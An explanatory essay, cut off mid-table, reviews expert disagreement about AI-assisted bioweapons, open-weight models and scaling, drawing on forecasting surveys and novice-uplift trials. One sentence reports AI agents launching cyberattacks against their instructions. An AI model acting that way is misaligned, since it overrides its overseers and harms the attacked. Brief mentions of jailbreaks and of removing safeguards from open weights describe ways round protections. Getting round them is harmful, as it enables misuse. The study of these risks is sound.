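# How experts disagree about catastrophic AI misuse, open models and the future of scaling

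## What do the experts disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer specialist questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since at least 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for an AI Safety Summit, researchers, company executives and officials have argued over whether people could use such systems to cause a catastrophe. The two most prominent fears are that a small group might make a biological weapon with AI's help and that a government might use AI to watch and control a whole population.

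Experts disagree about how likely catastrophic misuse of AI is, whether models that anyone can download add to the danger, and whether AI will keep improving as developers spend more on training it. People often treat these three questions as a single dispute between the worried and the unworried, but different evidence bears on each.

### How developers make a model

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. For example, a hospital could take the model inside a chatbot and train it further on radiological images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such models. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, images or other data. An algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its parts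 act on one another, to make the next prediction a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. People can score the attempts by rating answers, or a program can score them by checking a proof or testing code. When users run the finished model, many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better with more computing power for those steps. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that ends up ground and drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube", while a model with them went through a pencil and a candle before it reached a coffee bean.

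*Scaling* means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the weights and similar numbers inside the model). When Bengio and colleagues wrote, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. For most of the past decade, the gains came mainly from bigger training runs, but by 2025 a growing share came from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Two experts who disagree about "scaling" may therefore be talking about different stages. For example, an expert can think pretraining is running out of good text and still expect reinforcement learning to improve models.

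A *biological design tool* is an AI model that learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chatbots mostly spread existing know-how, while design tools can produce something new, so the two raise different worries. AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, are beginning to operate design tools for users.

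### Misuse, and how to measure it

*Misuse* is deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Harm that arises from an AI system's own behaviour is not misuse in this sense. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opened his September 2026 speech to the UN Security Council with an example of such harm, AI agents that had launched cyberattacks in violation of their instructions, and called the threat unprecedented (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Because his warning was about uncontrolled agents, it is poor evidence of his views on misuse by terrorists.

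*Safeguards* are the measures that developers take to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filtering questions and answers, and banning accounts. They work best on a *closed model*, which users reach only through the developer's service. Claude is an example. With an *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. A user can then train the refusals away on a private computer, where the developer sees nothing and can ban nobody. The same freedom lets a university study the model closely or a small company adapt it to a minority language. (Many people call these models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training code and data to themselves.)

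Biology poses another difficulty for safeguards because beneficial and harmful work often require the same knowledge. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many vaccine researchers.

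A dangerous-sounding answer does harm only if it makes a difference, and experts have two ways to judge whether it does. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. To measure it, researchers might give the same harmless laboratory task to two groups of *novices*, people with little or no training in it, let only one group use a chatbot, and compare their success. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing technology already allows. If a developer releases an open-weight model that can explain how a disease spreads, but any library or older model explains it equally well, the marginal risk of the release is close to zero, however alarming the answers look. Because the result depends on what the model is compared with, a model may give large uplift over a search engine and still add little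 marginal risk if thousands of people already have an equally good one.

### How the three questions connect

The danger of misuse depends on what models can do, who can use them, and what else an attacker needs. Scaling affects what models can do, and releasing model weights affects who can use them without safeguards. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, hands-on skill and the intent to kill large numbers of people, and these mostly do not depend on AI.

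Experts can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a decade seriously attempt a biological attack and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. There would be one successful attack about every 500 years. If AI raised the odds of success to one in a hundred, there would be one every 50 years, and if it also doubled the number of groups, one every 25. But if most attempts fail at a step where AI doesn't help, such as getting hold of materials, the odds would barely change and the interval would stay near 500 years. So an expert who thinks attackers mainly lack knowledge will see a rise in model ability as a large rise in danger, while one who thinks they lack skill, materials or motive can look at the same test scores and stay fairly calm.

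Scaling and open release also affect each other. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that holds, a safeguard on a closed model mainly delays misuse until open models catch up, and the speed of progress determines how much capability then becomes available without safeguards.

Surveillance fits this scheme differently because a government that wants to monitor its citizens already has staff, money and legal powers, and may be able to commission its own model. Neither a filter on a commercial chatbot nor a ban on open weights would necessarily stop it.

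### Who holds which view

Some of the starkest warnings come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that malicious people of ordinary ability will be able to rent an AI's intelligence. If enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Amodei also expects people who already have expertise to be able to do more damage than before. Safety researchers outside the companies share much of this concern. Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science can offer no guarantee against a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether AI systems cause it themselves or people use them maliciously, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*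 (2026). The statement doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so people who quote it as a forecast read too much into it.

Specialists in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, are on both sides. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and urges governments to build layers of defence before the ability to make AI-enabled weapons matures. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that having the skills for an attack does not mean wanting to carry one out. Quite a few scientists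 think current countermeasures are sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review.

Experts disagree about whose misuse of AI to worry about most. Amodei's main fear is misuse by people without training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled researcher who already knows the laboratory work. If those experts are right, studies of novices measure the less important part of the problem.

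Those sceptical about the risks of open models are mostly academics. Two prominent ones, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, want critics of open release to demonstrate its marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release itself adds, and have found much of the evidence too thin to do so. Their position is compatible with thinking that AI misuse in general is a serious problem.

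Researchers also disagree about the future of scaling. Some expect current training methods to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to hold them back. Others expect progress to speed up as AI takes over more AI research. Neither forecast implies a particular view about bioweapons.

An expert who is sceptical on one of these questions may not be sceptical on the others. A researcher may think that scaling is nearly exhausted and still fear misuse, because they believe existing models are already good enough to help an attacker. Another may expect rapid progress but favour open release because they think defenders need good models too. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, has similarly mixed views within biology alone. He told Transformer that uncertainty about how far off AI-designed pathogens are is "very, very worrying", but also that the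 great majority of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. He would still remove material on the microbiology of infectious disease from training data, even though this would hinder some research.

### What a large group could agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful guide to where experts stop agreeing. Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writing group included Kapoor, Bommasani and Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience who expects AI agents to put whole suites of biological tools within reach of ordinary users.

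On three core findings, Bengio and colleagues record a high degree of convergence. AI's abilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current methods of managing risk are getting better but remain insufficient. The contributors differed on how fast abilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether safeguards will prove adequate. Applied to the three questions, their text divides roughly like this:

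| Question | Common ground | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse, in biology | Models can give detailed information relevant to weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. | How much this raises the real danger, given the other barriers; whether novices or trained people gain more |
| Open-weight models | Users can remove safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall a released model. Open release also brings large benefits for research and for people with few resources. | How to estimate marginal risk; whether open models should face stricter rules or enjoy exemptions |
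| Scaling | Computing power, data and better methods can technically keep growing at an exponential rate until about 2030. | Whether that growth will go on yielding more capable models |

Experts disagree most widely about scaling. With the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030, judged all of them plausible, and found "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. If progress stalls, AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but stays unreliable and needs a lot of supervision. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If it continues at the recent pace, AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The range has since narrowed at the low end. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that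 take a skilled person a day or more, which already exceeds the stall scenario on that kind of work.

The document is limited by its age and scope. It draws on evidence from before December 2025, and it now covers only risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, without the treatment of privacy that the 2025 edition included. It is the broadest expert statement on biological misuse, but it mentions surveillance, the other catastrophe that people fear, only in passing and offers almost no guidance on it. It also makes no policy recommendations, and its listed contributors do not necessarily endorse every line.

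The newer *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations published in July 2026, takes a firmer tone. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel added that by the time clear evidence arrives, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's members come from every UN region, which gives the warning some weight. But Bengio led the work on both documents, this one jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two wholly separate groups would be.

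## How likely do experts think catastrophic misuse is?

Amodei, Bengio and the United Nations panel did not attach probabilities to their warnings. Several research groups have asked experts for estimates, which range from a fraction of a percent to well over half. Much of that gap arises because the groups asked about different events, from an AI-driven event that kills 50 people to an epidemic that kills more than 100,000.

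### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Each estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

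The participants then estimated the 2028 risk again for each of thirteen hypothetical abilities of large language models, assuming each in turn had been confirmed by a test in early 2026. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

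Participants also considered a more extreme case, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% in this case, and fell to 0.4% with countermeasures in place. The most capable models would have to stay closed, and their developers would have to protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests.

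A yearly probability is easier to picture as an average interval or a number of deaths. Since the event starts at 100,000 deaths, multiplying each probability by 100,000 gives the smallest average toll that it implies:

| What the experts assumed | Risk in 2028 | Average interval at that rate | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 333 years | 300 |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 67 years | 1,500 |
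| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years | 1,250 |
| The same, with closed models, jailbreak protection and order screening | 0.4% | 250 years | 400 |

The true expected toll would be higher, perhaps much higher, because the event also includes pandemics that kill millions. If the average such epidemic killed a million people, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. Nearly all years would pass without any such deaths, which is partly why people find the risk so hard to judge.

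By these figures, the countermeasures remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This is the most encouraging result in the survey, but it applies to all three measures together. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings mentions the jailbreak protection and the screening but omits the closed weights, so someone who read only the list could conclude that the experts thought the first two measures would be enough. The 0.4% estimate doesn't support that conclusion, and we can't tell from it how much of the reduction the experts attributed to closed weights.

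In the table, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk for an AI that lets half of all untrained people make a live virus than for one that does well on a troubleshooting test, although the first ought to be more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference of a quarter of a percentage point may be noise, but it is still a good reason to read both numbers only as "somewhere above 1%".

### A forecast that failed within months

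Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected it to match a group of top-performing virologists only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

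Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028, because the condition they had attached to that number had been met. But an expert who learns that a model has passed a test years early can either raise their estimate of the danger or decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

A later survey suggests that the second reaction, or something like it, is common. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the same institute, alongside a laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices. The trial's organisers first approached the institute in August 2025, so the participants answered after o3 had passed the virology test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now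 also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, so the survey can't show whether any individual expert changed their mind. But if specialists had generally accepted the 1.5%, it would be strange for a new panel to give the same estimate as the old baseline.

### Smaller events and higher numbers

The probabilities are far higher for less extreme events with later deadlines. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's estimate was 35%.

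Both groups of forecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall probability of very roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The panel's forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, and deliberate human weaponization of AI was in a lower tier with transport accidents. Many cyberattacks are also misuse, so the ranking doesn't show that misuse as a whole is a minor worry. But the 62% is not the chance of an AI-assisted terrorist attack, let alone a biological one. Its threshold of 50 deaths is also 2,000 times lower than the one in the epidemic surveys. The same panel's median expert gave a 1% to 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more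 than a tenth of humanity by 2050, depending on how fast AI advances.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got more alarming answers about the next few years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts judged 24 kinds of risk for the period to 2030. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% if governments and companies carry on as they are (reported in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*). The figure was still above 10% if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

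Over five years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5%, and a risk of 1.5% a year to about 7%, both far below 21%. The definitions explain some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy, so a large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. They also reported the panel's mean, whereas the epidemic surveys reported medians, and a minority with very high estimates can pull up a mean.

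The answer format may have raised the number. Experts had to divide their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and split it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The experts did not do this for every risk, since their estimates varied considerably. But all 24 risks came out above 5% even with countermeasures in place, as one would expect if uncertain people gave every level some probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study is better evidence that AI experts rank weapons and cyberattacks among their top worries than that the chance of catastrophe is one in five.

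The panel's results are less informative about surveillance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups surveillance with disinformation campaigns, automated censorship and propaganda, and the experts did not rank this category among the five most severe risks.

### The spread behind the medians

Both epidemic surveys arrived at 0.3%, but individual estimates varied widely. In the 77-person survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A quarter of the participants thought such an outbreak would happen about once in 20,000 years or less often, while another quarter thought it would happen at least once a century. The AI abilities in the 2025 survey raised the median only fivefold, so an expert's estimate depends much more on their general view of outbreaks than on their view of what a chatbot adds.

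The estimates are also lopsided. The 75th percentile is about three times the median, but the 25th is a sixtieth of it, so quite a few respondents regard the danger as close to negligible. A simple average would obscure this, because the quarter who gave 1% or more add at least 0.25 percentage points to it, whatever everyone else answered. The median better reflects what a typical specialist believes, though someone who has to plan for the worst may reasonably prefer the average.

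The 15 people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial also disagreed widely. Parry and colleagues found that this group's median estimate was lower, at 0.18%, but the middle half of estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

The largest survey to cover both engineered diseases and AI-assisted tyranny is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They released the results in 2024 and a peer-reviewed version in October 2025. About half of the participants (1,345) judged how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

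Among respondents, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The shares were higher for the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%), and slightly lower for worsening inequality (71%).

These percentages show how many respondents were concerned about a scenario, not how likely it is. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might call a scenario concerning because they think it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. A researcher who thinks an engineered pandemic has a one-in-a-thousand chance could choose "extreme" without contradiction. The participants were experts in building AI, with no particular knowledge of viruses or dictatorships,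 and they answered when models were far weaker than today's. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that concern about misuse was already widespread in the field in 2023, well beyond the company leaders and safety researchers who voice it most often.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. But its *FAQ* on methods, written after the journal had published the 2023 results, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

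### Who answered

The results of an expert survey depend on whom the organisers count as an expert. For the 2025 epidemic survey, they recruited from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, the major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about 11 in biosecurity only and about 8 in laboratory work only. People who work in biosecurity or attend workshops on it have often chosen the field because they think the danger is serious. They may well be right, but a panel of randomly chosen biologists might have given lower numbers. These were also not obvious places to find terrorism specialists, who could judge how many groups would try to cause an epidemic. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record on geopolitical questions, may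 fill some of that gap.

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited to the survey of AI authors took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts gives a fairly convincing reply. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid participants. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similar as the whole group, 5%. That comparison covers the extinction questions but not those about viruses and authoritarian rule.

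### Whether people can judge tiny probabilities

Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts a lot. Grace and colleagues asked half of their participants for the year by which machines would have a given chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the others for the chance of this happening by given years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The effect can be much larger for rare events. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI were nearly a million times lower when they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

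AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and many of its respondents gave 10% or more. This is a good defence of a 5% estimate, but it helps less with the epidemic surveys, where the disagreement is over fractions of a percent and respondents may barely distinguish 0.3% from 0.03%.

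People usually learn to judge probabilities by finding out whether they were right, but forecasters of catastrophic misuse get almost no such feedback. Suppose one expert thinks the yearly risk is 0.3%, another thinks it is 1.5%, and the risk stays constant. After one year without an epidemic, neither has much reason to change their mind. It would take about 57 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by two to one, and about 190 to favour it by ten to one. In a reply to critics, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgments, which required questions with quick answers, and that estimating extreme risks was never its goal. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, also co-wrote the 2025 epidemic survey. A careful guess can still be worth having, but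 the superforecasters' record on elections and wars is not a reason to trust their 0.3%.

The evidence from forecasts that can be checked is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* noted that both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The standing panel later made the same mistake. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure on one set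 of the problems soon after the survey closed.

The people surveyed alongside the laboratory trial made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help novices more than it did. Experts seem to underestimate how soon models will reach high scores, and to assume too readily that those scores will translate into practical help. Because these errors push an estimate of misuse in opposite directions, experts' past underestimates of benchmark scores cannot establish whether 0.3% is too low.

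### Accidents in the figures

The event in these surveys is broader than misuse. Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-caused" covers accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak, as well as intentional ones. The 2025 survey also described its event as "human-caused". If the term meant the same thing there, only part of the 0.3% concerns deliberate attacks, and the minimum of 300 expected deaths a year includes deaths from accidents.

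How much difference AI seems to make also depends on the share of accidents in the baseline. If, for illustration, half of the baseline were accidental, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would start at 0.15%. If deliberate attacks accounted for all of the 1.2 percentage point increase, that risk would rise to 1.35%, a ninefold increase compared with a fivefold increase in the total risk. But some of the increase could be accidental too, because if AI helps more untrained people work with viruses, more of them could make a fatal mistake.

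## How much does AI help people do dangerous biology?

Researchers can test whether AI helps untrained people work with viruses, at least with harmless substitutes. Some give people questions or planning exercises, and AI gives novices a large advantage on these. Others put people in a laboratory. In the only sizeable laboratory trial, the advantage was small and uncertain, and the participants used models that developers have since replaced several times.

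### The early tests on paper

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first controlled tests, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two AI models. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly worse and those made with the other slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the scores partly reflect the safeguards.

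OpenAI got round this problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. These gains weren't statistically significant either, but they were an early hint that AI may help people most when they already know the field.

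*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that controlled studies of this kind found little sign that general-purpose models helped much beyond what the internet already offered. That was a fair reading at the time. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these studies are about three years out of date as evidence about current models.

By 2025 AI models were scoring much higher on written tests. To get a question right in the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test from the 2025 epidemic survey, the test-taker must pick all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones. Expert virologists get about 22% of the questions right. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions from their own specialities, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%, according to *Section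 2*, an online digest of the model's system card (the developer's account of its abilities and risks).

Before o3, a developer could cite scores like these as reassurance, because a model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to replace them. That argument no longer works for this test, but it may still work for others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, against an expert baseline of 54%. Even a high score shows only that a model can answer a question an expert has phrased well. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

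### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what happens when novices question AI models themselves. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

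AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and other writers have repeated the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), while accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold. The effect is large on either measure, and even the bottom of the interval is well above one.

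On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' ability, because they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

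The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Many participants would therefore have done better by copying the model's answer. This suggests that people were still learning when to trust AI, and that the same models could help them more as they gain experience.

In a long virology design exercise, the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of AI's value to a novice is in finding the right information. But they had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this exercise is weaker evidence than the rest.

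They also found that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which shows that the safeguards of 2025 rarely got in the way of this kind of work. The figure doesn't measure how often safeguards fail, because it counts people who didn't mention a problem, not successful attempts to get a forbidden answer. Some of the questions also came from general science tests, which there is little reason for a model to refuse.

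### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work also requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make a common bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

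After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three for the internet group, but the individual attempts they describe include only two. With so few people, and an expert on hand for anyone who got stuck, these results don't establish much. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI can fail in the lab. When the team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and sound, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

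*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial by far. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. They blocked AI tools for the first group and gave the second the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

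Participants worked without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because together they resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus that participants made can't reproduce on its own. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the organisers had registered in advance that their main measure of success would be completing all three core tasks.

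These are the success rates, from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
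| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks and slightly worse on the main measure. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant: 80% of AI users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner.

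### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, with a success rate of 7.8% against 6.6%. Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI making success about two and a half times as likely.

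They also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would find a significant difference only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

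The main result also seems to have depended heavily on which group a few capable people happened to join. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% would have done both. At least 6.6% did, which suggests that the same few people succeeded at everything.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This estimate deserves some caution because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

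There was a similar pattern in how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are not independent. A separate model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

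Together, the results favour modest help over none. They also count against very large effects, because a fivefold gain is hard to reconcile with either interval. But a policymaker can't tell from them whether mid-2025 models left a novice's chance of finishing the whole sequence unchanged or doubled it.

### What forecasters expected

The outcome surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks:

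| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
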